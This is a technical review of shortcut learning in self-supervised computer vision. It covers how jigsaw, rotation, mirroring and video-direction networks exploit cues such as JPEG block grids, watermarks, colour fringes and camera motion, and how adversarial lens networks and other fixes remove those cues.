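Later work indicates that the best difficulty depends on the network and the images. Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, lengthened the list from 100 arrangements to 10,000 and used the frozen features to classify Pascal photographs. The score rose by 1.9 points for AlexNet but by 5 points for ResNet-50, a deeper network. Wallace and Hariharan (2020), in *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, found that 2,000 arrangements worked better than either 100 or 10,000. They used a smaller network and shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves little detail in each tile, a ninth of the picture. *Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (2019) reports that harder puzzles made from medical scans improved downstream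 results up to a point, after which further difficulty had little effect.

Ambiguity is a serious problem in the original task partly because the network has to identify the whole arrangement, so swapping two tiles of sky is as wrong as misplacing all nine. Some recent uses of jigsaws avoid this. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) and *PuzzleCraft* (2025) use reinforcement learning to train language models that also accept images, on puzzles whose answers a program can check. In *PuzzleCraft*, the reward is the fraction of tiles in the right place, so an answer with two of nine tiles swapped still scores 7/9. However, partial credit does not discourage shortcuts, because the model gets the same reward whether it places a tile by matching its edges or by recognising what it shows.

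### Line matching and stylised images

Wallace and Hariharan trained jigsaw networks on 16 image collections and found several signs that the networks relied on low-level cues. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the network identified the correct arrangement 77% of the time. But a linear classifier trained on its frozen features recognised only 26% of the characters, while a fully supervised network recognised 79%. They summed this up as "line-matching is not understanding". They describe only resizing, random cropping and mirror flips as augmentations, so their networks may have lacked the gaps between tiles and other fixes. The result may therefore overstate how much a carefully prepared jigsaw depends on lines.

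Wallace and Hariharan also trained networks on half the classes in each collection and tested them on puzzles from all the classes. A network that solves puzzles by recognising particular kinds of object should do worse on kinds it has not seen. For rotation, features tended to transfer better in collections where pretext accuracy dropped more. Jigsaw networks showed no such pattern, and in almost every collection they did about as well on new classes as on familiar ones. Wallace and Hariharan suggest that these networks used low-level cues, which carry over to any class, alongside some knowledge of objects.

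Some image collections offer almost no way to solve the puzzle as intended, by recognising parts and arranging them. A tile cut from a close-up of fabric, for example, looks much like the whole picture. Wallace and Hariharan argue that a network can do little with such images except use low-level properties such as chromatic aberration. Changing the gap between tiles or the normalisation would not make it learn about objects from these images.

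Another approach is to remove texture from the training images. In *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020) smoothed the surfaces in photographs while keeping the outlines sharp, and trained a jigsaw network on both the smoothed and the original versions. Its score for classifying Pascal photographs rose from 74.82% to 76.77%, but its detection score fell from 61.98% to 61.59%.

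They also tried Stylized-ImageNet, an existing collection in which a program has repainted each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Its makers wanted supervised networks to rely less on texture and more on shape. The style is unrelated to the object's category, so texture stops being a useful clue. In the supervised experiments of Mishra and colleagues, a network trained on the stylised images and then on ordinary ones scored 75.1% at Pascal detection, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training.

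For jigsaws, pretraining on stylised images cut the classification score from 74.82% to 13.81% and the detection score from 61.98% to 28.13%. Mishra and colleagues hypothesise that the repainting left regularities in the texture, which the network quickly learned to use. If so, the remedy for one low-level cue introduced another. As evidence, they point to the training curve, which levelled off early, at about 6,000 steps.

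They did not identify the regularities. All nine tiles of a puzzle share one style, so recognising the style would not reveal the arrangement. For the texture to reveal it, the texture would have to vary predictably across the picture. The stylised images also look unlike the ordinary photographs in the downstream tests, which could account for part of the drop. A network trained only on smoothed photographs still scored 74.52% at classification, but smoothing changes a photograph much less than stylising does.

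## Rotation prediction, watermarks and an adversary that hides shortcuts

Rotation prediction avoids most of the cues that let networks solve patch puzzles without recognising anything. The network receives one whole photograph, so it has no borders to match or tiles to compare for brightness. Colour fringes don't help, because their pattern looks the same after a quarter-turn. Gidaris and colleagues wrote that the images didn't need to be specially prepared to prevent trivial solutions. Minderer and colleagues later found that logos, watermarks and other text can also reveal which way up a photograph is.

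### Rotation without resampling

Gidaris and colleagues gave their network all four versions of each photograph together, which worked significantly better in early experiments than choosing one at random. The loss for a photograph is

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\ln p_k(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the photograph after $k$ quarter-turns and $p_k(x_k)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct angle. This makes any property that rotation leaves unchanged useless. A network that relied on average colour, for example, would give the same four probabilities for every version. Those probabilities add up to 1, so its loss could never fall below $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the value for guessing. A useful cue has to turn with the photograph.

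Careless rotation could introduce such a cue. After a turn of, say, 30 degrees, an image's pixels no longer line up with the square grid, so the program calculates each new pixel by blending several old ones. This leaves a slight blur with a regular pattern. Changing an image's scale or proportions causes the same problem, which is partly why Gidaris and colleagues rejected those alterations.

Rotating a photograph by 90, 180 or 270 degrees moves its pixels without blending or changing their colours. For 90 degrees, the program swaps the photograph's rows and columns (a transpose) and then flips the result vertically. For 180 degrees, it flips the photograph vertically and then horizontally, and for 270 degrees, it flips it vertically and then transposes it.

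Gidaris and colleagues also tried eight angles in steps of 45 degrees, cropping the images to exclude the empty corners that diagonal turns create. A classifier trained on the resulting features labelled 88.51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.06% for four angles. They suggested that the diagonal turns left visible artefacts and that eight angles are harder to tell apart. The difference is small, and they give no spread between runs, so this result is weak evidence for either explanation.

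*Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that other angles would have caused trouble. Woehrer trained networks on JPEG photographs to estimate any angle from 0 to 360 degrees. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid that turns with the picture. One network had an average error of 2.84 degrees. When Woehrer saved the rotated test images as JPEGs again, which laid a new upright grid over the turned one, the error rose to 24.45 degrees.

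In another test, Woehrer blurred away the original grid and added a new one at 20 degrees to the contents of the photograph. Two networks' predictions followed the grid on 97% of the images, but still had the correct quarter-turn on about 90%. A square grid looks the same after a quarter-turn, so the networks were using the contents for the rough orientation and the grid for the exact angle. The four angles used by Gidaris and colleagues are a quarter-turn apart, and therefore rule out this shortcut as well as the blending artefacts.

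The output format also affected whether networks learned to use the grid. All the networks that Woehrer trained on the large photograph collection to choose among 360 one-degree bins relied on it. Networks that output the sine and cosine of the angle hardly used it, and re-saving the images raised their error by only about 0.4 degrees. Woehrer suggests that this is because one-degree bins reward any cue that reduces the error below a degree, whereas the sine-and-cosine loss barely changes once the estimate is within a degree or two.

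### Does judging orientation require recognising objects?

Gidaris and colleagues argued that to predict a photograph's rotation, a network has to find the main object, identify its type and orientation, and compare this with how such objects usually appear. They offered attention maps as evidence, which highlighted eyes, noses, tails and heads. To make a map, they raised the strength of each feature in a layer to a fixed power and added up the results at each location. The maps resembled those of a network trained on human labels. They also turned with the photograph, so the network responded to the same parts of an animal at all four angles.

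The maps make it less likely that the network ignored objects altogether. But they show where a layer responds strongly, and a strong response does not necessarily determine the network's answer. Gidaris and colleagues published maps for only a few photographs, and a map of a photograph without a watermark cannot show how the network would treat one.

They found better evidence by tracking object accuracy during training. Every 20 passes through the data, they paused rotation training and trained a new object classifier on the features learned so far. Object accuracy rose along with rotation accuracy. If the network had been improving only by detecting artefacts, object accuracy should have stalled. Stuhr and Brauer (2020), in *Don't miss the mismatch*, ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with a different network. The gap between its object recognition error and its rotation prediction error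 widened as training continued. Both errors can fall while the gap grows, so this is consistent with the earlier result, but it suggests that later progress on rotation helped object recognition less.

Wallace and Hariharan judged rotation to be the pretext task that relied most on the meaning of images. On traffic signs, house numbers and handwritten characters, the better a network predicted rotations, the better its features worked for classification. The features did much worse on birds and aircraft, with less than half the accuracy of fully supervised networks. A network can tell that a bird is upright without knowing its species. When they used the rotation network to find the images most similar to a given bird, they got birds in the same pose but with completely different colours. The claim that the network must identify the type of object is therefore too strong, at least for types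 as similar as two species of bird.

Conversely, language models that accept images recognise a wide range of objects but can fail to identify how a photograph has been rotated. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on rotations that people judged correctly more than 97% of the time. None of the models could reliably distinguish 90 degrees from 270. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

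In Wallace and Hariharan's experiments, rotation prediction failed most strikingly on microscope images of colon tissue. Tissue on a slide has no natural way up, so predicting its rotation should be impossible, but the network was right 95% of the time. Its features then gave less than 60% accuracy at classifying the tissue, compared with 79% for a network with random weights. Wallace and Hariharan concluded that the network had found some hidden cue, but they did not identify it. The microscope's lighting or the way it scans a slide might mark a direction in every image. Flips and transposes could not remove the cue, because it was in the images before they were rotated.

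### Watermarks, text and black bars

The cues that Minderer and colleagues found were also in the photographs from the start. A network can use text in two ways. Letters have a right way up, and a network can learn their shapes far more easily than the shapes of animals. The position of a mark can also be enough, even if the network can't recognise the letters. If a picture agency puts its logo in the bottom right corner of every photograph, each of the four possible rotations puts the logo in a different corner. An anticlockwise quarter-turn moves it to the top right, a half-turn to the top left, and a three-quarter turn to the bottom left.

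Other cues give only part of the answer. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning on Document Images* (2020) notes that lines of text on a scanned page run horizontally at 0 and 180 degrees and vertically at 90 and 270. A network can separate these pairs without learning anything about the document. The paper calls this a shortcut and replaces rotations with flips, which keep the lines horizontal. Black bars above and below a film frame have the same effect. A network that recognised only the bars would be right half the time, and its loss would fall from 1.39 to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It would still have to learn something else to tell upright from upside down.

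Researchers could try to find and remove each of these cues by hand, as they had done for patch puzzles. For example, *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Computer Vision Tasks* (2019) warns that rotation training on full images could lead to a trivial solution, so it uses crops instead. But a crop can still contain text, and any new collection of images may have cues that nobody has thought of. Minderer and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on a researcher noticing the cue.

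### How the lens network works

The method assumes that the features a network learns to use first are also the easiest for an adversary to attack. The adversary is the lens network, which calculates a correction for every pixel of the rotated image and adds it before the encoder receives the image. The lens has 3.87 million weights, compared with 23.51 million in the encoder, so it can make only fairly simple changes.

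The two networks train at the same time. The encoder's weights change so as to lower the pretext loss on the altered images, and the lens network's weights change so as to raise it. Write $A(x_i)$ for the altered version of image $x_i$. The lens network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - A(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

In the simpler version of the method, the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the pretext loss with its sign reversed, so the lens network is trained to make the encoder's predictions worse. The remaining term is a reconstruction penalty, the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Without it, the lens network could raise the pretext loss by turning every image grey, and the encoder would have nothing to learn from. The weight $\lambda$ controls how heavily changes to the image are penalised. A high $\lambda$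 restricts the lens network to small changes that do a lot of damage to the encoder's predictions, such as smudging a watermark, while a low $\lambda$ lets it alter larger parts of the picture.

Another version, for tasks with a fixed list of answers, pushes the encoder towards the answer to which it gives the lowest probability. Suppose a photograph has been turned by 90 degrees, and the encoder gives this angle a probability of 0.97 and 180 degrees the lowest probability, 0.003. The simpler version pushes the 0.97 down, while the least-likely version pushes the 0.003 up, as though 180 degrees were the correct answer.

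The two versions differ most when the encoder is confident. The encoder calculates a score for each angle and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the simpler version, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct angle's score is $1 - 0.97 = 0.03$, so the lens network receives only a weak signal about how to change the image. Under the least-likely version, the slope with respect to the 180-degree score has magnitude $1 - 0.003 = 0.997$. The least-likely loss also cannot fall below zero, whereas the simpler loss falls without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero.

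For most tasks, Minderer and colleagues trained the encoder on both original and altered images so that it would work on both. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the method to training with human labels and found another reason to include the originals. When their classifier received only altered images, it stopped using a shortcut once the lens network had hidden it. Training then no longer pushed the lens network to hide the shortcut, so the shortcut returned and the cycle repeated. Adding unaltered copies reduced these swings.

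After training, the encoder processes each image twice, once in its original form and once as altered by the lens network. Minderer and colleagues join the two 2,048-number representations into one of 4,096 numbers for the downstream classifier. If the lens network has hidden something useful, the classifier can still use it from the half that comes from the original image.

### Planted shortcuts

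To test their assumption, Minderer and colleagues added known shortcuts to CIFAR-10 and trained encoders to predict rotation. In one version they put a small arrow in a corner of each image, and in another they shifted the colour channels relative to one another to create colour fringes. Real fringes spread out evenly from the centre, but these pointed in one direction and so revealed the rotation. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to recognise the ten kinds of object.

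| Images used for rotation training | Without lens network | With lens network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.8% | – |
| With arrow | 17.8% | 76.8% |
| With colour shift | 19.3% | 73.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the model trained with the arrow learned almost none of what rotation training normally teaches about objects. The lens network restored 59 of the 64 points lost to the arrow and 54 of the 62.5 lost to the colour shift. Its output images show that it had learned to remove the planted cues.

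This is cleaner evidence of harm than the experiments on colour fringes in patch puzzles, because the researchers knew exactly what the cue was and changed nothing else. It is also the worst case, because the planted cues are in every image and always give the right answer, whereas most ordinary photographs have no watermark.

### Gains on ImageNet

Minderer and colleagues then applied the lens network to four pretext tasks on ImageNet: rotation, relative position, jigsaws and exemplar training. Exemplar training makes eight altered copies of each photograph and trains the encoder to give those copies similar representations and other photographs different ones.

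They also compared the lens network with a simpler adversary, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM works out whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the encoder's loss, then shifts every value by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. It has no network of its own and calculates the changes separately for each image. The scores below are the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet's object categories, averaged over three runs.

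| Pretext task | No adversary | FGSM | Lens network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6% | 48.1% | 48.6% |
| Exemplar | 43.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Relative position | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Jigsaw | 37.2% | 39.3% | 40.9% |

The lens network helped with every task, but it added only 2 points for rotation, compared with 59 for the planted arrow. This suggests that either watermarks and other easy cues do limited harm to rotation training on ImageNet, or the lens network only partly removes them. The choice of encoder can matter more. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained several networks on rotation and got 41.7% with one common design and 47.3% with another of the same depth.

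FGSM achieved about three-quarters of the lens network's gain for rotation and nearly all of it for relative position. Its changes look like noise, so they're hard to connect with particular shortcuts, and much of the improvement may come from making the task harder in a general way. The lens network had a clearer advantage when the ImageNet-trained encoders were tested on Places205, the scene dataset. It improved the scores for all four tasks by 1.2 to 2.0 points, while FGSM lowered the exemplar score by 1.4 points and the jigsaw score slightly.

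Joining two representations gives the classifier more weights to adjust. To allow for this, Minderer and colleagues gave the classifier for the ordinary encoders two identical copies of the representation. The extra copy added no information, but it raised the rotation score on ImageNet from 45.9% to 46.6%. The lens network scored 46.9% using only the representation of the altered image, so it also helped without joining.

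On Places205, joining the representations lowered the rotation encoder's score from 41.8% with the altered image alone to 40.6% with both. An ordinary rotation encoder with a single copy of its representation did better than the joined version, at 41.3%. As Minderer and colleagues say, joining ensures that shortcut removal never reduces the information in the representation, but a classifier can still make worse use of a longer list of numbers.

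They also tested whether the encoders relied on shape or texture, using images in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. Networks tend to classify such images by texture, whereas people go by shape. Encoders trained with the lens network relied on shape more often than those trained without it, which supports the view that the lens makes encoders rely less on superficial features.

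### What the lens network changed

FGSM's changes are hard to interpret, but Minderer and colleagues could see what the lens network had altered by subtracting its output from the original image. For rotation prediction, the network mostly changed the heads and feet of animals, which tend to be near the centre. It also concealed text and watermarks, and made large changes in the corners, where logos often appear. These results support both Gidaris and colleagues' account and its critics, since the encoder used parts of animals as well as writing.

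The lens network's changes for the other tasks were less related to objects. For exemplar training, it changed the colour of the whole picture, which suggests that the encoder had been matching copies by their average or dominant colour. For relative position, it mostly altered colour fringes at sharp edges. For jigsaws, it made broad colour changes towards the image borders and altered the brightness of edges.

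These findings agree with the fixes researchers had already devised by hand for patch puzzles. When Minderer and colleagues stopped converting some images to greyscale, the lens network compensated in all three tasks that normally include this step, and in exemplar training the encoder did better without the conversion. The lens network could also partly replace the random patch shifts in the relative-position task.

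The lens network was more useful on images from video. Video frames contain channel logos, credits and black bars, and are less carefully selected than ImageNet's photographs. Minderer and colleagues trained rotation encoders on a million frames from YouTube videos. Without the lens network, these encoders did worse than those trained on ImageNet. With it, they made up about half of the difference on ImageNet's categories, and on Places205 they did about as well as an ordinary encoder trained on ImageNet.

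The researchers then applied the YouTube lens network and the ImageNet one to the same photographs and looked for those on which the two differed most. The six photographs that the ImageNet network changed much more all contained dogs, which are unusually common in ImageNet. The YouTube network mainly made larger changes to photographs with strong horizontal or vertical edges, and Minderer and colleagues guess that it had learned to alter black bars. It was also more sensitive to overlaid text. The encoder has more chances to learn things that are common in a collection, so a dog's face can become an easy cue in one collection and a black bar in another.

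### Shortcuts the penalty protects

The lens network removes small marks much more readily than faint changes spread over the whole image, because the penalty adds up squared changes across all the pixels. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1. Erasing a mark of 20 by 20 pixels by changing all three channels by 0.5 costs

$$400 \times 3 \times 0.5^2 = 300.$$

Changing every pixel of a 224-by-224 image by only 0.1 costs

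$$50{,}176 \times 3 \times 0.1^2 \approx 1{,}505,$$

about five times as much. Minderer and colleagues met this problem in the relative-position task. The lens network could not replace the step that gives each patch the same average colour and contrast, and they attribute this to the cost of shifting the colour of a whole patch. The planted colour shift was easier to remove because displacing a channel changes pixel values mainly near edges, and leaves smooth areas almost as they were.

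Müller and colleagues used a different penalty, based on the share of the picture that their lens network replaced, and did not penalise small shares. They too had more success with small marks. In one experiment they trained a classifier to distinguish geese from pelicans in greyscale photographs, with a different logo or watermark for each bird, and tested it on clean photographs. The logo reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 51.9%, close to chance, and the lens network raised it to 74.1%. Watermark text across the whole image reduced accuracy to 52.4%, and the lens network raised it only to 61.0%. They assume that real features of objects cover more of an image than shortcuts do, and leave shortcuts such as backgrounds and lighting to future work.

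When Minderer and colleagues applied their lens network to SimCLR, a contrastive method whose designers had already tuned its augmentations carefully, ImageNet accuracy stayed below the original 68.9% at every setting of $\lambda$. But the average score on a benchmark of 19 varied tasks rose from 48.8% to 51.5%. Scores rose on specialised images and on tasks about the structure of a scene, but fell slightly on ordinary photographs. So whether the lens network had removed a harmful shortcut or a useful feature depended on the downstream task.

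### Easy cues that are useful

Minderer and colleagues trained lens networks with different values of $\lambda$. In a photograph of a dog, the networks altered the eyes and nose at a $\lambda$ of 2,560, when changes were penalised most heavily, but did not change the legs until $\lambda$ had fallen to 320. So the features that Gidaris and colleagues took as evidence of recognising objects were also among the first that an adversary altered.

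The lens network cannot distinguish an eye from a watermark, since both are small, easy to learn and good indicators of which way is up. Eyes are more useful for the tasks people want the encoder for, but the lens network's loss does not include those tasks.

On ImageNet, training on the altered images alone gave better features than ordinary training, so the benefits outweighed the loss of useful features. Minderer and colleagues got this result by trying five values of $\lambda$ for each task and reporting the accuracy for the best one. They could not have chosen it by pretext accuracy, because the lens network is meant to make the pretext task harder. The method finds easy cues automatically, but a person still has to use a labelled downstream task to decide how many to remove.

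Joining the representations leaves the choice of cues to the downstream classifier, which receives both the eye and the watermark and learns from its labels how much weight to give each. This works if the watermark is unrelated to the labels. But Müller and colleagues point to watermarks on the horse photographs in Pascal VOC 2007, the collection most often used in early transfer tests. A classifier trained on that collection can recognise horses partly by the watermark, and this will still work on test photographs that carry the same mark. An encoder that has learned about watermarks could then score higher on the transfer test because of its shortcut.

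## Mirrored photographs and reversed videos

Mirroring a photograph moves its pixels without blending them, as a quarter-turn does, and reversing a video only changes the order of its frames. Neither operation leaves a trace of its own, so a network trained to detect one might have to learn which way writing runs or how water falls. But networks also learned to use differences in how cameras and compression software process left and right, and filming habits that look odd in reverse.

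### Detecting mirrored photographs

In *Visual Chirality* (chirality means handedness), Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell photographs from their mirror images. They wanted to measure how much mirroring changes photographs in general, partly because researchers routinely add mirrored copies to their training data and assume this does no harm. They did not test the networks on a downstream task, so their experiments show which cues a network finds but not how much those cues harm its representation.

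Networks trained from scratch always learned to use low-level signals that the researchers could not interpret. The researchers therefore started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet's labels, hoping that the features it had learned for recognizing objects would lead it to use better cues. They trained it on about 700,000 Instagram photographs of people, each shrunk to 512 by 512 pixels. It was right 92% of the time, which was surprising because people often find the task difficult.

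To find out what the network was using, Lin and colleagues made heatmaps called class activation maps. The network's last convolutional layer produces a list of features for each cell of a 16-by-16 grid over the picture. The network averages these lists and computes a weighted sum to get its answer, so applying the same weights to one cell gives that cell's contribution. Many of the maps peaked near the corners of the photographs, in one case in a dark corner with nothing obvious in it. Lin and colleagues attributed these peaks to traces of JPEG compression, possibly combined with traces of how cameras record colour.

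They then trained a second network on random crops instead of shrunken whole pictures, so the edges of the original were usually missing. For a third, they also removed photographs that contained text. They tested all three networks on new Instagram photographs and on a sample from Flickr.

| Training images | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures, resized | 92% | 57% |
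| Random crops | 80% | 59% |
| Random crops, no text | 74% | 55% |

Guessing gives 50%. Cropping lowered accuracy by 12 points on Instagram but raised it by 2 on Flickr, which suggests that much of the original accuracy came from something peculiar to the Instagram files. But cropping also removes part of the scene, so some of the 12-point drop may reflect the loss of legitimate cues. The low Flickr scores are also ambiguous, because every Instagram photograph in the set contained a person, whereas the Flickr sample included landscapes and close-ups, which may offer few cues of any kind.

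After cropping, the heatmaps highlighted more meaningful features. Lin and colleagues sorted the features at the peak of each map into 500 clusters by similarity. Some clusters contained shirt collars, which usually button on a consistent side. Others contained watches, which people mostly wear on the left wrist, or phones held up to a mirror. A network trained on portraits reached 81% accuracy, and 60% on a separate collection of faces. After examining its clusters, the researchers checked two habits by hand and with gaze-tracking software. About two-thirds of the people with a visible parting had parted their hair from left to right, and more than two-thirds looked towards the left.

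But some clusters from the cropped Instagram photographs centred on sharp edges, and the researchers suspected that low-level traces were still contributing. Their theory explains why these traces might remain after cropping.

### The commutativity argument

Here $T$ denotes mirroring and $J$ denotes a processing step such as compression. An ordinary training photograph of a scene $x$ is $J(x)$, and mirroring it gives $T(J(x))$. A photograph of a real scene that was the mirror image of $x$ would be $J(T(x))$. If the two are equal for every image, $J$ and $T$ commute, or $JT = TJ$. The mirrored photograph is then identical to a genuine photograph of the mirrored scene, so the processing leaves no evidence of the mirroring.

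The formal version concerns probabilities. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of an image before processing, and suppose mirroring makes no difference to it, so that $D(x) = D(Tx)$. After processing, the probability of an image $y$ is the total for all the images that $J$ turns into $y$:

$$D_J(y) = \sum_{x:\,J(x)=y} D(x).$$

Lin and colleagues use group theory to prove that $D_J$ is also symmetric if $J$ and $T$ commute. A shorter proof is possible:

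$$D_J(Ty) = \sum_{x:\,J(x)=Ty} D(x) = \sum_{z:\,J(Tz)=Ty} D(Tz) = \sum_{z:\,J(z)=y} D(z) = D_J(y).$$

The second step writes each $x$ as the mirror image of some $z$, which is always possible because mirroring can be undone. The third step uses both assumptions. Since $JT = TJ$, the condition $J(Tz) = Ty$ becomes $TJ(z) = Ty$, and undoing the mirroring on both sides gives $J(z) = y$. By symmetry, $D(Tz) = D(z)$.

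A step that doesn't commute with mirroring can leave a cue, but it doesn't have to. Suppose $J$ moves every picture one pixel to the right, with the last column reappearing on the left. This doesn't commute with mirroring, because moving right and then mirroring is the same as mirroring and then moving left. But if every picture was already equally likely to appear in any position, moving them all doesn't change the collection, so it stays symmetric. Lin and colleagues therefore needed experiments to find out whether JPEG compression and other common steps leave a cue.

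### JPEG blocks and colour filters

JPEG compression separates a picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and typically halves the resolution of the colour channels. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, starting from the top left, and stores an approximation of each block. At half resolution, a colour block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original picture. If the picture's width is not a multiple of 16, some blocks at the right edge are incomplete, and the software has to handle them differently.

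In a picture 100 pixels wide, six 16-pixel colour blocks cover the first 96 columns and leave a strip 4 pixels wide on the right. Compressing the picture and then mirroring it moves the strip to the left and puts the block boundaries 4, 20 and 36 pixels from the left edge. Mirroring first and then compressing leaves the strip on the right, with boundaries at 16, 32 and 48, so compression and mirroring do not commute at this width. At 112 pixels, exactly seven colour blocks fit, and the boundaries are in the same places either way. At 104 pixels, a multiple of 8, the brightness blocks fit exactly, but the colour blocks leave half a block over.

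Arch Linux's *JPEGTRAN(1)*, the manual for a program that mirrors JPEG files without decompressing them, describes the same obstacle. The program can move only complete blocks, so by default it leaves any partial column of blocks at the right edge in place.

Lin and colleagues confirmed the pattern by computing $J(T(x)) - T(J(x))$ for images of random noise. For JPEG compression, the difference was zero only at widths that were multiples of 16. When they chose sizes at random, it was nonzero more than 90% of the time, as expected if only one width in 16 gives zero.

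"Visual Chirality" also analyses demosaicing, the step that gives a digital photograph its full colours. In most cameras, each point on the sensor measures only red, green or blue, through a grid of coloured filters. Software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring points. In a common layout, one row of filters runs green, red, green, red, and the next runs blue, green, blue, green. Mirroring changes the upper row to red, green, red, green if it is four filters wide, but leaves it unchanged if it is five wide. Demosaicing therefore commutes with mirroring only when the width is odd, meaning that only then can the two steps be swapped without changing the result. JPEG compression commutes with mirroring only when the width is a multiple of 16. No width meets both conditions, so demosaicing followed by JPEG compression never commutes with mirroring.

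### Noise images and random crops

To test whether networks could learn these cues, Lin and colleagues generated random-noise images, in which left and right are statistically identical. They applied demosaicing, compression or both, and trained a new network to detect mirroring in each case. The table gives the predictions for three widths and for random crops that exclude the edges of larger images.

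| Processing | 99 pixels | 100 pixels | 112 pixels | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | No cue | Cue | Cue | No cue |
| JPEG compression | Cue | Cue | No cue | No cue |
| Both | Cue | Cue | Cue | Cue |

Every prediction was correct. No network did better than 50% when the theory ruled out a cue, but the networks were almost always right when it allowed one. They reached 100% on random crops of images that had gone through both steps.

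Cropping removes the JPEG cue because a crop could have come from anywhere in the picture. Without the picture's edges, a mirrored grid of blocks looks like an ordinary grid that starts at a different point. The same is true of the colour filters, since mirroring the row green, red, green, red is equivalent to shifting it by one pixel.

The combination still reveals mirroring because the two grids are fixed relative to each other. In the layout described above, the odd-numbered columns of the sensor contain green and blue filters and the even-numbered ones contain red and green. Every JPEG block starts at an odd-numbered column, so its leftmost column always has blue filters and its rightmost column always has red ones. Mirroring swaps the two, and shifting the picture cannot undo this without also moving the blocks out of alignment.

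Noise contains nothing else to learn, so these experiments isolate camera traces about as well as such tests can. For the same reason, they don't show how much a network relies on these traces when it can also use collars and writing. Real photographs also go through further steps, and a website that shrinks a picture before compressing it again, for example, would disturb the one-pixel alignment between filters and blocks. Camera traces may therefore have helped the Instagram networks reach 80% and 74% on crops, but nobody has measured how much.

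### Lens fringes and rotations

The argument applies to any change that can be undone. Lin and colleagues used it to explain Doersch and colleagues' finding that colour fringes from a lens revealed the relative position of patches. Here $T$ moves the scene by some distance $v$. If a patch looked the same wherever it was, a network could not tell where it came from. But moving the scene before the lens acts on it gives a different result from moving the finished picture. If the lens shrinks green by a fraction $\varepsilon$, green moves by $(1-\varepsilon)v$ in the first case and by $v$ in the second. This difference of $-\varepsilon v$ revealed the relative position of two patches.

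Rotating a photograph around the centre of the lens produces the same fringes as photographing a rotated scene, so the fringes don't help with predicting rotation. The same is true of mirroring, as long as nobody has cropped the picture off-centre.

JPEG compression could create a shortcut for rotation prediction on whole, unresized photographs. The square grid of JPEG blocks looks the same after a quarter-turn, but any incomplete blocks start at the right and bottom edges and move to other edges when the picture is rotated. Lin and colleagues did not test rotations.

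### Playing videos backwards

In *Seeing the Arrow of Time*, Pickup, Pan and colleagues (2014) had similarly asked whether a program can tell if a video is running forwards or backwards. They worried from the start about compression, because most video formats store many frames as changes from other frames, usually earlier ones, which might leave a trace of the original direction. They chose high-definition clips from YouTube and shrank them to blur such traces. They also included some clips that people had reversed before uploading, so that YouTube compressed the frames in reverse order. They then filmed 13 videos of rolling tennis balls with a camera that compressed each frame separately. A classifier built on hand-designed descriptions of motion got 12 of the 13 right.

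That classifier could use only the kinds of motion its designers had chosen to describe. *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time* (Wei, Lim and colleagues, 2018) instead trained a deep network to learn its own cues from much larger video collections. The network's input was optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each point moves from one frame to the next, without colours or textures.

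In a longer version of the paper, Wei and colleagues first tested the network on simulated billiards, where they controlled the physics. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the game looks equally plausible forwards and backwards, and the network scored 50%, as expected from guessing. It scored 97% with only friction added and 95% with only energy loss added. It also scored 85% on 167 shots from real tournaments, although it had trained only on simulations. The network could evidently learn the physical signs of time's direction.

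### Borders, camera movement and compression

On UCF101, a collection of videos of 101 kinds of human action, the network's accuracy was 98%. Wei and colleagues suspected that much of this accuracy didn't come from the actions. About 46% of the videos had black borders, which compression had left slightly lighter than pure black. This faint brightness changed over time in a way that looked different in reverse. When the researchers made the borders pure black and trained the network again, accuracy fell to 90%. If the change affected only the videos with borders, accuracy on those fell by about 17 points.

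To find the next cue, the researchers took the 1,000 test clips on which the network was most confident and grouped them into 20 clusters by their last-layer features. They then estimated the camera's motion in each clip. In some clusters the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. People tend to zoom in more often than they zoom out when filming, and a reversed zoom-in looks like a zoom-out, so a network can use camera motion to guess whether a clip has been reversed.

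To test this, the researchers used software to cancel the camera's movement, which worked on only some of the videos. On those videos, accuracy fell from 88% to 75% after stabilisation. The drop shows that camera movement mattered, though stabilising a video warps its frames and could also remove some useful information about motion.

Pickup and colleagues had worried most about the cue left by compressing successive frames. This compression is almost impossible to undo, so Wei and colleagues collected 16,900 shots from Vimeo that had never gone through it. They removed the borders, stabilised the shots, and made two further copies of each with H.264, the most familiar format of this kind. They compressed one copy running forwards and the other running backwards. A network that relied on the direction of compression would do well on test videos compressed in the same direction as its training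 videos, and badly on those compressed in the opposite direction.

Changing the direction of compression between training and testing hardly affected the scores. A network trained on forward-compressed videos scored 58.9% on forward-compressed test videos and 58.8% on backward-compressed ones. All nine combinations of training and test sets scored between 58.1% and 59.1%.

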